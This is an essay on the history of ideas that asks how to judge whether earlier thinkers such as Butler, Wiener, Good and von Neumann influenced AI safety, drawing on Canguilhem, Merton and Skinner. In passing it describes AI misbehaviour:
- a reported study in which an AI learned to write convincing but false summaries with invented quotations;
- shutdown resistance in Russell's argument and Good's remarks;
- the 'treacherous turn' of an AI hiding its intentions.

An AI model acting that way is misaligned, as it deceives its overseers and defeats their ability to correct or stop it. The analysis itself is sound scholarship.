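# Precursors and Influence in the History of AI Risk Ideas: How to Test Whether an Earlier Thinker Shaped AI Safety

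## The claim that AI safety had precursors

Many histories of AI safety include, near the start, some version of the sentence "Turing and Wiener warned of this decades ago." AI safety is the field of research that tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, up to and including human extinction. Most of its institutions date from after 2000, when both men were long dead. Journalists make similar claims. For example, *Quote of the day by pioneer of cybernetics Norbert Wiener* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reprinted a remark of Wiener's about automatic machines and slave labour, under a headline that described him as "foreshadowing" the loss of human jobs in the years to come.

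The usual word for someone in Turing's or Wiener's position is precursor: an earlier thinker who, in hindsight, seems to have gone part of the way towards a later idea. It sounds like a single claim. In fact a person who says that Turing and Wiener warned of this decades ago may mean any of four things:

1. Priority: the earlier author said it first.
2. Similarity: the earlier author said the same thing as the later one.
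3. Influence: the earlier author's work caused the later idea, in the sense that it made a difference to what a later author thought or wrote.
4. Canon: the earlier author now belongs to the field's list of ancestors.

Claims about priority, similarity, influence and canon each need different evidence. Dates settle priority, and a single older text is enough to overturn a claim to it. Judging similarity requires reading the two texts side by side, and the answer will usually be a matter of degree. Influence is a causal claim about what the later author would have written if the earlier work had never existed. A thinker is in the canon if enough of the field's current surveys and textbooks list them, whatever happened in the past.

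None of the four implies any of the others. Suppose someone printed a pamphlet in 1840 predicting from astrology that machines would rule mankind, and nobody has opened it since. If no older text made the prediction, the pamphleteer has priority and nothing else. An engineer who worked out the whole modern argument in 1990, years after other people had published it, and left it in a drawer has only similarity. Influence alone is more common than it sounds. The statistician I. J. Good's 1965 paper, which appears regularly in these histories, based its account of the brain on a modified version of the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory of cell assemblies. Hebb therefore shaped the paper, but his theory was about brains, not dangerous machines, and one would not expect to find him listed among the precursors of AI safety. A mistake can produce canon alone, as when one survey credits a famous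 scientist with a warning the scientist never gave and later surveys copy it.

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's recollection of a conversation with John von Neumann about technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Von Neumann thus used the word long before Vinge made it famous. But Vinge took him to be "thinking of normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect", which Vinge considered the essence of the singularity. If Vinge's reading is right, von Neumann has priority for the word, but his idea was very little like Vinge's.

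Whether Turing counts as a precursor depends on how much similarity is required. Turing wrote that we should expect machines to take control. *Mocking AI Panic* (2015) also quotes his view that the prospect was "remote", though not "astronomically remote", and that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next millennium. Someone who now expects such machines within a few years agrees with Turing about the outcome but considers it far more urgent.

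### Two ideas about dangerous machines

The word "this" in "warned of this" also needs to be defined. Modern arguments about AI risk rely heavily on two ideas, and historians have found precursors of both.

The intelligence explosion is the idea that machines able to design better machines would improve very rapidly beyond human ability. Good gave the classic statement in his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that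 it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The word "explosion" implies speed, but the argument doesn't establish how fast the process would run. Vinge later added that each generation of machines would create more intelligent successors on a still shorter time scale. Good's abstract opens by saying that the survival of man "depends on the early construction" of such a machine, which shows that the argument is not in itself a warning. The idea has since moved closer to practice. *International AI Safety Report 2026* records progress in AI systems' ability to automate AI research, and treats that ability as something that could speed up a loss of human control.

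A misspecified goal is a goal given to a machine that differs from what its makers want, so that pursuing it well does harm. The machine can do this harm without breaking down or turning hostile. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt from a mountain of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Another example was a machine that learns from war games and then decides when to push the button in a real war. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of the country's survival. Wiener added that such a machine could work too fast for people to know in time that they should turn it off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell generalizes the problem in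 *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019). He argues that AI's "standard model" has machines pursue a fixed objective that humans specify, but that humans cannot specify it completely and correctly. Yoshua Bengio, another computer scientist, wrote in an endorsement printed in Russell's *Human Compatible* of machines that "do what we ask but not what we really intend".

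Experimental evidence supports the second idea. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a study in which people with limited time gave feedback on summaries that an AI system had written. The researchers wanted accurate summaries, but the feedback rewarded summaries that seemed accurate. Over time, the system learned to write summaries that were more convincing and less true, often with invented quotations that the raters took for real ones.

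The two ideas are logically separate. The bottle factory could ruin its owner without superhuman intelligence, and an intelligence explosion among machines with the right goals might be a very good thing. Many of the most alarming scenarios combine the two ideas in a machine that is far more capable than people and works towards the wrong end. Russell argues that people could not simply switch such a machine off, because it would foresee the attempt and prevent it in order to reach its objective. His argument depends on both the machine's capability and its wrong goal. Good's famous passage describes the explosion and Wiener's factory illustrates the wrong goal, but neither contains the whole joint argument.

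### The people

Nine names come up repeatedly. Samuel Butler, an English novelist, suggested in "Darwin among the Machines", an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, that machines were evolving and might supplant humans. He returned to the theme in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). Alan Turing, a British mathematician, laid much of the foundation of computer science in the 1930s and wrote about thinking machines around 1950. John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician, was a founder of game theory and helped to design early computers. Norbert Wiener, a mathematics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living organisms and machines. I. J. Good, a British mathematician and statistician, was chief statistician in Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War.

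The other four are later authors whom these five may have influenced. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and science-fiction writer, popularised the word "singularity" for the moment when machines surpass human intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, at first to build safe advanced AI. It later turned to the dangers of AI and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the subject to a wide public. Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard AI textbook and published *Human Compatible* in 2019.

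### How published histories put it

Historians of the field seldom say which of the four claims they are making, and they often make several on one page. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023) make three in their academic chapter, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. They write that the intelligence explosion was "first posited" by Good, which is a claim of priority. They find an old fear of rebellious creations "echoed" in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* and in Butler, which is a claim of similarity. They also write that the speculative arguments of the twentieth century have had a "profound influence on later thinkers", which is a claim of influence. This last claim is easy to support for Good and Vinge, because Vinge, who they say draws heavily on Good, reproduces Good's passage and credits him. Supporting the general claim would require similar evidence for each of the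 other later thinkers.

*International AI Safety Report* is more careful, or at least claims less. It says that concerns about losing control of AI "date back to the earliest days of computer science" and names Turing, Good and Wiener as pioneers who voiced them. The passage identifies similar, earlier concerns but doesn't claim that they influenced later work. It also helps establish the field's official list of ancestors, as surveys written for policymakers often do. The report attributes the recent prominence of these concerns to some researchers now expecting highly capable AI sooner than they used to, an explanation that doesn't depend on anyone having read Wiener.

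Klainerman (2026), a sceptic, discusses the 2023 statement in which hundreds of AI researchers and executives put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* places the statement's "true origin" in an essay that Vinge published in 1983. "Origin" can mean priority or influence. If Klainerman means that Vinge was the first to make the underlying argument, he contradicts himself a few pages later, where he has Good making it in 1965 and says that Vinge "adopted" it. If he means that the worry reached the signatories through Vinge, that may well be true of some of them, but he offers no evidence about what any signatory had read. The lines he quotes from 1983 also do not mention extinction, only a world that will "pass far beyond our understanding". Vinge did name the physical extinction of the human race as a possibility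 in his 1993 essay.

Less formal histories are even quicker to treat similarity as influence. pedrochaves's *History of AI Risk Thought* is a community-written page that goes back to work by Muehlhauser (2012), who compiled a timeline of early AI risk ideas. It describes science-fiction writers such as Karel Čapek as "picking up" Butler's idea but doesn't show how the idea reached them. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* states that Wiener's concerns have "no doubt influenced" those of today's researchers, but gives no evidence. By contrast, *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people had discussed AI risk for years, notes only a "strong overlap" between Wiener's article and the forum's themes. Anyone can check that similarity by reading the two.

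### What is at stake

Credit is the most obvious stake. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits Good with the concept, Burden and colleagues trace the term to von Neumann, and Klainerman traces the extinction warning to Vinge. These claims are largely about different things, so much of the apparent disagreement over who came first disappears once one specifies whether the concept, the term or the warning is meant.

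Precursors also lend a field respectability. In 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, called the people promoting AI safety Luddites. Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, answered that the label would then cover Turing and Wiener too, in which case "the word has lost its meaning". Russell argued similarly in 2019 that Good, Turing, Wiener and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had all raised concerns and could hardly be called unqualified to discuss AI. This argument requires only that the precursors were eminent and shared the worry, not that anyone now working on AI safety learned it from them. The field needed such allies enough that the reviewer of *Human Compatible* on the blog Slate Star Codex, in *Book Review* (2020), was impressed by how "bizarrely normal, respectable" the book was even with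 all the strange material about superintelligence left in.

People draw opposite conclusions about the danger itself from the same list of early warnings. Freethink's article points out that neither Butler's prophecies nor Wiener's came true. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, finds the history of technology "littered with apocalyptic warnings" and thinks the present alarm is unwarranted. Wiener answered a version of this objection in 1960, when people dismissed Butler's predictions by arguing that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put into it. He replied that Butler's machines had involved only power, while the new ones involved a certain degree of thinking. Others may see in the same record a series of able people reaching one conclusion over a century. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they had reached it independently, and weaker if the later thinkers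 got it from the earlier ones.

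## Canguilhem's case against precursors

Historians of science have distrusted the word "precursor" for decades. The best-known reasons come from Georges Canguilhem, a French philosopher and trained physician who wrote mostly about the history of biology and medicine. In *A Vital Rationalist*, Canguilhem (1994) borrows J. T. Clark's name for the habit of finding precursors everywhere, "the precursor virus", and calls the habit "an unmistakable symptom of incompetence for epistemological criticism". He means that people who celebrate precursors have not checked whether the earlier and later thinkers meant the same thing.

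His argument, which dates from 1968, has four steps:

1. In a coherent system of thought, every concept is related to every other concept. What a concept means therefore depends on the system it belongs to.
2. To say that a precursor went part of the way towards a later idea is to compare two journeys. Nobody can do that unless both ran along the same path.
3. To put both thinkers on one path, the historian has to lift the earlier one out of his own system and place him in the later one, as if concepts and experiments kept their meaning when moved.
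4. The earlier thinker never stood in the later system. The historian put him there, so the precursor is something the historian made.

Canguilhem calls the precursor a "counterfeit historical object". He compares a precursor to a runner who is found, much later, to have been ahead of everyone in his own day but behind the eventual winner. But nobody in the runner's day knew of any such race. He thought that if precursors really existed, science would only appear to have a history, because its truths would have been there all along and people would differ only in how early they reached them.

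Canguilhem quotes a related point from Alexandre Koyré, a historian of the Scientific Revolution, who wrote that "no one has ever regarded himself as the 'forerunner' of someone else", or could have done so. Writers can hope for successors but cannot know what they will think, so the label cannot describe anything the writers were trying to do. Koyré concluded that regarding people as forerunners is the best way to avoid understanding them. He was less severe than Canguilhem, though, and grants in the same passage that an idea can originate in one mind and produce results in another, and that historians can trace problems and their solutions over time.

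Even people who know Canguilhem's argument find it hard to stop naming precursors. In *Georges Canguilhem y la Epistemología Histórica*, Silveira (2024) explains the precursor virus to non-specialists, but begins by naming Canguilhem as one of the main precursors of a movement in philosophy.

Canguilhem's argument rests mainly on the claim that a concept's meaning depends on the whole system it belongs to. In its strongest form, this claim is hard to believe. An astronomer who changes her mind about the age of the universe does not change what she means by "planet". But the argument requires only that some concepts take so much of their meaning from their system that a similar sentence in another system may mean something else. Historians have to find out whether that is true of each concept they study.

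Canguilhem says that to justify the comparison, a historian must show explicitly that two researchers tried to answer the same question, for the same reasons, with the same guiding concepts, and that those concepts were "defined by identical systems". Until someone has shown all this, he thinks it arbitrary to say that one researcher finished what the other started.

### Aristarchus and Maupertuis

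Canguilhem denies that Aristarchus of Samos was a precursor of Copernicus, although the Greek astronomer put the sun at the centre of the universe some 1,800 years earlier and Copernicus invoked his authority. In the old cosmology, "down" meant towards the centre of the universe, where the earth was. Moving the centre changes what up and down mean, and it also changes the size of the universe. Copernicus criticised earlier astronomers because their theories were not rational systems. He had to build a new system to accommodate these changes, so a hypothesis about the sun alone was not the first half of his work.

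This may be unfair to Aristarchus. Archimedes reports that Aristarchus made the sphere of the stars enormously large to fit a moving earth, so he had worked out at least one of the consequences. The test also cannot settle whether Aristarchus influenced Copernicus, because Copernicus could have taken encouragement from him even if the two meant quite different things by a central sun.

Pierre-Louis Maupertuis, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, traced extra fingers through several generations of a Berlin family and supposed that both parents contributed particles to the child. Some writers have therefore called him a precursor of Gregor Mendel, whose experiments with peas founded genetics. Canguilhem replies that Mendel set his own problem and solved it with a new concept, the independent hereditary character, which is a trait inherited separately from others.

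*In Defense of Presentism* (Hull 1979) describes a similar trap for readers of Darwin. Darwin commented on three-to-one ratios in inheritance, which students of genetics now learn to associate with Mendel, so a modern reader is likely to think that Darwin had just stumbled on the key to the subject. But Darwin believed that varying numbers and kinds of tiny particles, which he called gemmules, contributed to each trait. A three-to-one ratio is a clue only to someone who suspects that each parent contributes a fixed number of units, so Darwin had no reason to make anything of it.

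### Who founded the theory of the reflex?

Canguilhem worked out his longest example in a 1955 book on the reflex, an automatic movement such as a blink. In a reflex, a stimulus travels from the surface of the body to a nerve centre, which sends an impulse to a muscle. In 1833 two physiologists, Marshall Hall in England and Johannes Müller in Germany, published accounts that treated the spinal cord as this centre. The search for their precursor turned into a political quarrel.

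In 1858 A. L. Jeitteles, a professor of medicine at Olmütz in Moravia, argued that the true founder of reflex theory was George Prochaska, a Prague anatomist who had written in 1784 about the reflection of nervous impressions. Jeitteles invoked the "eternally grateful memory of our Czech fatherland" and claimed that Prochaska's book already contained the entire theory. He took little interest in whether Hall or Müller had ever heard of it.

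Emil du Bois-Reymond, Müller's student and successor in Berlin, replied the same year that Descartes had described reflex movement correctly a century and a half before Prochaska. Canguilhem finds two motives for this reply. Müller had just died, and if Descartes had come first, nobody could use Prochaska to diminish Müller. Du Bois-Reymond also believed that living things were mechanisms, so he preferred to credit Descartes, who had described animals as machines, rather than Prochaska, whom du Bois-Reymond considered vague and inconsistent. Later historians repeated the attribution to Descartes. One of them, Franklin Fearing, did so several times without examining where it came from.

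Descartes, one of the supposed founders of the reflex concept, described something different. The concept comes from optics. A nerve centre sends back an impression as a mirror sends back light. The comparison makes sense only if what goes in and what comes out are the same kind of thing, and in Descartes's physiology they were not. He thought a sensation tugged on a thread inside the nerve, and the brain responded by releasing a fluid, the "animal spirits", which flowed down the tube around the thread and inflated the muscle. Canguilhem likens the tug to pulling a bell cord and the response to blowing air into an organ pipe. Both are mechanical, but one is not a reflection of the other. Descartes used the phrase "reflected spirits" once in all his work, to explain behaviour that is not strictly a reflex.

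Canguilhem gives the credit to the English physician Thomas Willis (1621–1675). Willis thought that the spirits flowed along the nerves in both directions, and he compared them to light, so the idea of reflection came easily to him. He used the term "reflex motion", defined it by contrast with direct motion, and gave scratching as an example. The rest of his physiology was fanciful. He thought that when the spirits reached the muscle, they met particles in the blood and exploded like gunpowder.

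Prochaska placed the reflection in the spinal cord and the lower brainstem, whereas Willis had assumed that it happened in the brain. He also recognised that people are conscious of some automatic movements and not of others. Both ideas are part of the later theory, but they leave out much of it. Prochaska thought that reflexes served the organism's self-preservation, while Hall wanted a mechanical account that excluded sensation and consciousness. The theory of 1833 also depended on the Bell–Magendie law, that sensory and motor impulses travel through separate nerve roots, which physiologists worked out only between 1811 and 1822. Prochaska therefore fails the test on guiding concepts, however one judges his question and his reasons.

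Canguilhem concludes that by 1800 the definition of a reflex combined parts from six people rather than coming from a single founder, and he lists who supplied each part.

### Whether any idea could pass

This history of the reflex does not meet Canguilhem's own standard, that two people can share a concept only when they share a system. Willis thought that nerves worked like fuses, and no modern physiologist does, so by that standard he did not have the modern concept of the reflex either. Chimisso (2003), in *The tribunal of philosophy and its norms*, points out that Canguilhem uses the current concept of the reflex to judge which earlier concepts belong to its history. He thus connects Willis with modern physiology, although their theories are completely at odds. She thinks his method works best when it exposes a supposed continuity as an illusion.

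Taken literally, the requirement of identical systems would mean that no idea has a history. Even Vinge, who took the intelligence explosion directly from Good, held different beliefs about computers in 1993 than Good did in 1965. The requirement would rule out saying that they shared the idea, so it is not much use for telling real influences from imagined ones.

Canguilhem has a partial reply. In his work on the reflex he calls some concepts "theoretically polyvalent", meaning that more than one theory can contain them. His example is the reflection of light, which fits both a particle theory and a wave theory. If the reflex is such a concept, Willis and Müller could share it without sharing a physiology. But this concession undermines the first step of his argument against precursors, which tied every concept to every other. The test that remains is looser and more usable. It requires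 both authors to have the same question and the same reasons, and to define their guiding concepts in the same way, whatever else they believed.

*In Defense of Causal Presentism* (Virmajoki, 2022) suggests defining the history of science as the study of whatever past events and practices led causally to present science, however little they resembled it. Because this definition does not depend on sameness, an idea can have a history even if its meaning changed at every step. But the historian must establish the causal links, and resemblance alone is not enough to do that. This approach excludes a prophetic book that nobody read, but includes Hebb's theory of the brain, which shaped Good's paper.

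### Degrees of resemblance

In his 1967 essay *On the History and Systematics of Sociological Theory*, the sociologist Robert K. Merton distinguished three degrees of resemblance between earlier and later ideas. In a rediscovery, the two ideas are identical in substance or serve the same function. In an anticipation, they overlap, but the earlier author does not draw out the same implications. In an adumbration, the earlier idea only vaguely foreshadows the later one, and its author follows up almost none of its implications. Most people use "anticipation" more broadly, for any earlier statement that resembles a later idea, whether or not anyone later knew of it.

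Merton also named the fault of adumbrationism, which is hunting for faint foreshadowings of an idea and treating them as the idea itself. He gave its practitioners a mock creed: the new discovery is not true; if it is true, it is not new; if it is both, it is not significant. Louis Dutens, whom Canguilhem uses as an extreme case, wrote in 1776 that Hippocrates knew about the circulation of the blood and that the ancients had the Copernican system.

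Merton and Canguilhem would have agreed about Dutens, but they disagree about the top of the scale. Merton (1963) discusses how scholars had observed more than once that several people often make the same discovery independently. He calls this the "repeated rediscovery of the same facts and associated hypothesis", and adds that the point is not to ask who said it first. Merton identifies an idea by what it asserts and by its function, so he accepts that different people at different times can have the same hypothesis. Canguilhem would first ask whether they had defined it within the same system, because he identifies an idea by the other ideas around it.

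Merton's scale describes the history of the reflex concept more fairly than a simple pass or fail. Descartes at most adumbrated the concept, while Prochaska anticipated a good part of what Hall and Müller later wrote. But the scale's grades have no sharp boundaries, so a historian who is fond of a candidate can usually argue for a higher grade.

### What present knowledge is good for

The argument over precursors is part of a larger one over presentism, the practice of writing about the past from the standpoint of the present. Many historians of science treat presentism as a plain error. If it always is one, then it is a mistake to start from modern ideas about AI risk and look for earlier versions of them.

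Hull thinks that some presentism is a mistake and some is unavoidable. A historian would be wrong to assume that Darwin meant by "gemmule" what geneticists now mean by "gene". But historians rely on present knowledge all the time. If Darwin had written that snow is black, a historian would look for an explanation, because snow was white in the nineteenth century too. Historians also need present knowledge to explain the past to today's readers. Someone who has learned Mendelian genetics will misread Darwin's ratios in a predictable way, and only a historian who knows the same genetics can warn them.

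Chang (2020) goes further in *Presentist History for Pluralist Science*, arguing that present concerns inevitably affect which questions historians choose. His slogan is "like funerals, history-writing is for the living". People who object to presentism usually object to whiggism, the view of the past as an imperfect version of the present, which is only one kind of presentism. Even whiggism can be useful. A plaque on a chapel in Leeds calls Joseph Priestley the discoverer of oxygen. Priestley would have said that he had discovered "dephlogisticated air", so the plaque gets his view wrong, but it corrects the popular belief that all the credit belongs to Antoine Lavoisier.

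Loison's *Critical presentism* (2026) defends a position between these two. He argues that historians should avoid anachronism, but that present-day science can and must be a major resource for understanding the past. His example is his own collaboration with biologists on the Baldwin effect, an evolutionary idea from the 1890s, which he says benefited both history and biology.

These views are closer to Canguilhem's than they sound. Loison's approach builds on his, as Chang notes, and Canguilhem used the modern reflex to decide what to look for in Descartes and Willis. The positions are compatible as long as historians use present knowledge only to choose their questions and look to the old texts for the answers. A historian can reasonably ask who wrote about machines taking control before there were computers, but answering that Samuel Butler "warned about AI" credits him with addressing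 a subject that did not yet exist.

### Butler's machines

Butler was a 27-year-old sheep farmer in New Zealand when he wrote "Darwin among the Machines". He had read *On the Origin of Species* there with enthusiasm, and in December 1862 he published a dialogue explaining it in *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper. His letter on machines appeared in the same paper the following June, under the name Cellarius.

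Butler applies Darwin's way of reasoning to machinery. He proposes sorting machines into genera and species, and treats the small knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe as a rudimentary organ, left over from a part that once had a use. He says that machines are developing far faster than animals and plants ever did, and that people keep giving them more power to regulate themselves. He predicts that man will eventually be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, inferior but domesticated and on the whole well treated. Butler then calls for an immediate war to the death against every machine. He adds that if people reply that this is impossible, they only prove that they are already slaves.

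*Erewhon* (1872) is a novel about a traveller who finds a country that destroyed most of its machines centuries earlier, after a scholar had argued that they would supplant mankind. In the treatise, which Butler gives at length, the scholar also argues that machines could become conscious even though they have little consciousness now, since molluscs have little either and yet higher animals evolved. He answers the objection that machines cannot reproduce without people by pointing out that red clover cannot reproduce without bees, yet nobody concludes that it has no reproductive system.

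Some reviewers thought these chapters were meant to make Darwin's theory look absurd. Butler denied it in the preface to the second edition, and he wrote to Darwin in May 1872 to apologise for the impression. He said he had first developed the idea for fun, and then put it in the novel to show how easily a little ingenuity can make an absurd proposition plausible. His intended target was Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which the bishop defended Christianity by drawing analogies with nature. If this is true, the satire used Darwinian reasoning but was not aimed at it.

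Butler had an obvious motive for reassuring Darwin, and he was explaining in 1872 what he had meant in 1863. Still, his other writings support his account. In 1865 he argued in the same newspaper for the opposite view, that machines are extra limbs worn outside the body, and in *Erewhon* he gives this view to a second scholar. People seriously trying to raise an alarm don't often argue the other side with equal relish.

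On the full test, Butler resembles writers on AI risk only in general terms. He asked what sort of creature would succeed man, and what follows if one reasons about machines as Darwin did about species. Writers on AI risk ask whether people can build machines more capable than themselves and keep them under control. Both questions concern who will end up in charge, but Butler's machines are steam engines and watches, and the danger comes from people's growing dependence on them. The reasons for asking differ even more. Wiener wanted to change how people used real machines, whereas Butler, by his own account, was amusing himself and then parodying a style of argument.

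The gap is widest for the guiding concepts. Butler's are descent, rudimentary organs, reproduction and domestication. The central claim of the intelligence explosion is that more intelligent machines speed up the improvement of machines, and Butler's account has no such feedback. People design his machines, and they improve them because they benefit from doing so. A reader who knows about the intelligence explosion will seize on Butler's remark that machines already help to produce other machines, much as Hull's reader seizes on Darwin's ratios, but a machine that makes parts for another machine is not designing a better one.

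Butler's account has no misspecified goal, because nobody gives his machines an objective. He comes close to a current worry when he suggests that people may no longer be able to get rid of their machines. But his people cannot bring themselves to try, because they can no longer live without the machines, whereas in Russell's argument the obstacle is that the machine resists.

The surrounding system was Victorian natural history for Butler and is computer science for the modern argument. He therefore fails every part of Canguilhem's strict test, and he fails the looser version too. On Merton's scale, the letter is at most an adumbration of the intelligence explosion. It comes closer to anticipating a different modern argument, that people could lose control gradually by relying on AI systems that each seem useful at the time. Calling the letter an early warning about superintelligence is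 what the historian Quentin Skinner called prolepsis, reading a past work by its later significance instead of by what its author could have meant.

Butler could still have influenced people who meant something quite different. Turing mentioned *Erewhon* when he predicted that machines would take control, and he may have taken a serious idea from Butler's joke.

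## Skinner on anticipation and on what a claim of influence must show

Historians of political thought have also argued over precursors. Much of that argument goes back to *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas*, an essay that Quentin Skinner, a historian at Cambridge, published in 1969 and revised in 2002. Skinner attacked colleagues who read the great political books for "dateless wisdom" about questions that people in every age supposedly ask. Canguilhem had objected to precursors because concepts change their meaning between systems. Skinner thinks that most claims about anticipation ignore the author's intentions, meaning what the author could have been trying to do by writing a particular sentence for a particular audience. He also lists conditions for proving influence that are so strict that hardly any real case meets them.

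### Anticipation and prolepsis

One error Skinner criticizes is the "mythology of doctrines", the expectation that every classic writer held a view on every topic that historians consider central to the subject. A historian who expects to find a doctrine can usually construct one from a few stray remarks.

Marsilius of Padua, a fourteenth-century political thinker, for example, made some remarks in his *Defender of the Peace* on the executive role of a ruler and the legislative role of the people. He got them from Aristotle and was not discussing political freedom. A modern reader sees in them the separation of powers, which has been a familiar condition of political freedom since the American Revolution. But that doctrine grew out of an argument first made some two centuries after Marsilius died, that the Roman Republic's decline into an Empire showed how dangerous it is to give one authority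 all the power.

Scholars still argued about whether Marsilius had founded the doctrine. Lewis (1963), in *The ‘Positivism’ of Marsiglio of Padua*, reported that this claim and others like it had "evaporated on closer inspection". Skinner would accept the verdict, but he thinks the claim didn't need closer inspection to be rejected, because Marsilius could not have meant to contribute to a debate whose terms did not yet exist.

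Skinner thinks the search for anticipations comes from the same habit. Once a historian has the finished doctrine in mind, earlier writers seem to have nearly reached it, and the historian credits them with clairvoyance or blames them for falling short. But nobody can fail at something without having tried to do it. Skinner calls it meaningless to say that Locke's theory of signs anticipated Berkeley's metaphysics, since Locke can scarcely have intended to anticipate Berkeley. This overstates the case, because the claim may mean only that Locke wrote something similar earlier, which anyone can check without knowing what he intended. It becomes a mistake when a historian offers it as an account of what Locke was doing.

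The "mythology of prolepsis" is a different mistake, in which the historian confuses a work's later significance with what its author meant by it. Lamb, in *Quentin Skinner's Revised Historical Contextualism*, recalls one of Skinner's examples, the charge that Rousseau bears "special responsibility" for totalitarian government. Totalitarians may have learned something from Rousseau, but that would be a fact about how his books were used after his death, and it could not show that he was arguing for a kind of state nobody had yet seen.

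A historian who turns Marsilius into a theorist of separated powers is wrong about what Marsilius thought. A historian who reads Rousseau in light of the twentieth century may be right about the effects of his books, and wrong only in treating those effects as what Rousseau meant. Because such a reading can be partly right, prolepsis is harder to notice than the first mistake. It is also more tempting when the influence was real, because the more a book changed later events, the harder it is to read the book without thinking of them.

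Oakley (2006) defends prolepsis in *In praise of prolepsis*. It is hard to tell which parts of medieval political thought matter, and he suggests judging them by how far they helped to shape what is unusual about Western political thought as a whole. He expects critics to accuse him of prolepsis for this. The accusation would be unfair if, like the more careful presentists, he uses later significance only to decide what to study. Skinner's own definition allows an observer to find significance that a text's author never suspected.

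### Muehlhauser's timeline

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, published *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of ideas about AI as a potential catastrophe. It runs from Butler in 1863 to Vinge in 1993, and nearly every entry has a heading in modern terms. Skinner's complaints are fair to some of these headings but not others, so the timeline is a good test of them.

The 1947 entry is Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands*. Its machines follow a Prime Directive "to serve and obey and guard men from harm", so they interfere in every part of human life and lobotomise people who resist. Muehlhauser files the story under "perverse instantiation", Bostrom's term for achieving a goal in a way that fits its wording but defeats the purpose of whoever set it. Bostrom's book was two years from publication when Muehlhauser cited it, so he linked to a placeholder comment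 he had posted beneath the timeline.

The label is anachronistic, but it describes the story well, since Williamson did not need Bostrom's vocabulary to write about a good rule with terrible results. The same entry also carries the heading "fragility & complexity of human values", which implies more because it names a thesis about why the problem is hard. According to this thesis, people value so many different things that no short rule captures them all, and leaving one out can ruin the result. Williamson's story illustrates the thesis, but he could have written it without having any view on why the problem is hard.

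The 1977 entry is Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1*, about a computer worm that learns to improve its own intelligence. The worm fakes its own death to grow in secret and later turns on people. Muehlhauser files this under "treacherous turn", another of Bostrom's terms. The events match, but Bostrom uses the idea to argue that a clean test record proves little, since an AI system might behave well while it is weak precisely because it intends to behave badly once it is strong. In Muehlhauser's summary, Ryan's program hides from people instead of earning their trust. Crediting the novel with the treacherous turn treats a plot twist as an argument, much as Marsilius's readers treated his remarks as a doctrine.

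The headings misrepresent von Neumann most. Muehlhauser lists two von Neumann texts, from 1948 and 1949, as a "precursor idea to intelligence explosion", and writes that in the later one von Neumann "came very close to articulating" it. Von Neumann was discussing automata that build other automata. He thought that such a machine can usually produce only machines simpler than itself, but that above a certain level of complexity it can reproduce itself or make something more complex. He wrote that the process could then become "explosive".

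Von Neumann's subject was complexity, and the passages mention neither intelligence nor people losing control, though that word will stand out to a reader who knows Good's argument. "Came very close" suggests that he was heading for Good's conclusion and stopped short. One commenter on the timeline goes further and proposes that von Neumann may have been the first to speak explicitly of machines making machines "more intelligent than themselves", but his words in 1948 were "higher entities". Still, he had more of the later argument than Butler did, because he had the idea that a product can surpass its maker and then make something that surpasses itself.

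Filing Good's passages under modern headings does not distort them, because he was asking the modern question. In a 1959 text that Muehlhauser quotes, Good already gave the core of his 1965 argument and added that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1970 he explained that people could not rely on switching such a machine off, since it could arrange to choose its own operators and later replace them with robots.

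The heading on Butler's letter, "machine intelligence as an existential risk to humanity", is the clearest case of prolepsis. It presents the letter's current place at the top of lists like this one as part of what Butler meant.

Muehlhauser, though, had aims other than recovering what these authors meant. When a reader doubted that the timeline was worth the effort, he answered that a history could show how many people had been involved, reduce "unwarranted hero worship", and help predict how often people reach such conclusions independently. He had also seen a remote chance of finding a good idea in the old literature that he had not met elsewhere, but he reported that he did not find one.

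A list of dated resemblances is enough to reduce hero worship, but estimating how often people reach the ideas independently requires knowing who had read whom, which the timeline seldom records. Muehlhauser writes in his introduction that the ideas developed gradually "as they passed from mind to mind". If they did, the entries are not independent, and counting them would overstate how many people worked out the danger for themselves.

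Muehlhauser may have failed to find a new idea in the old texts because later writers had already absorbed everything worth keeping. Or perhaps someone who searches old texts with a list of modern ideas in mind will mostly notice those ideas, which is roughly what Skinner would predict. Either way, Muehlhauser knew the ideas before he read their supposed precursors, so for him, at least, the old texts were not the source.

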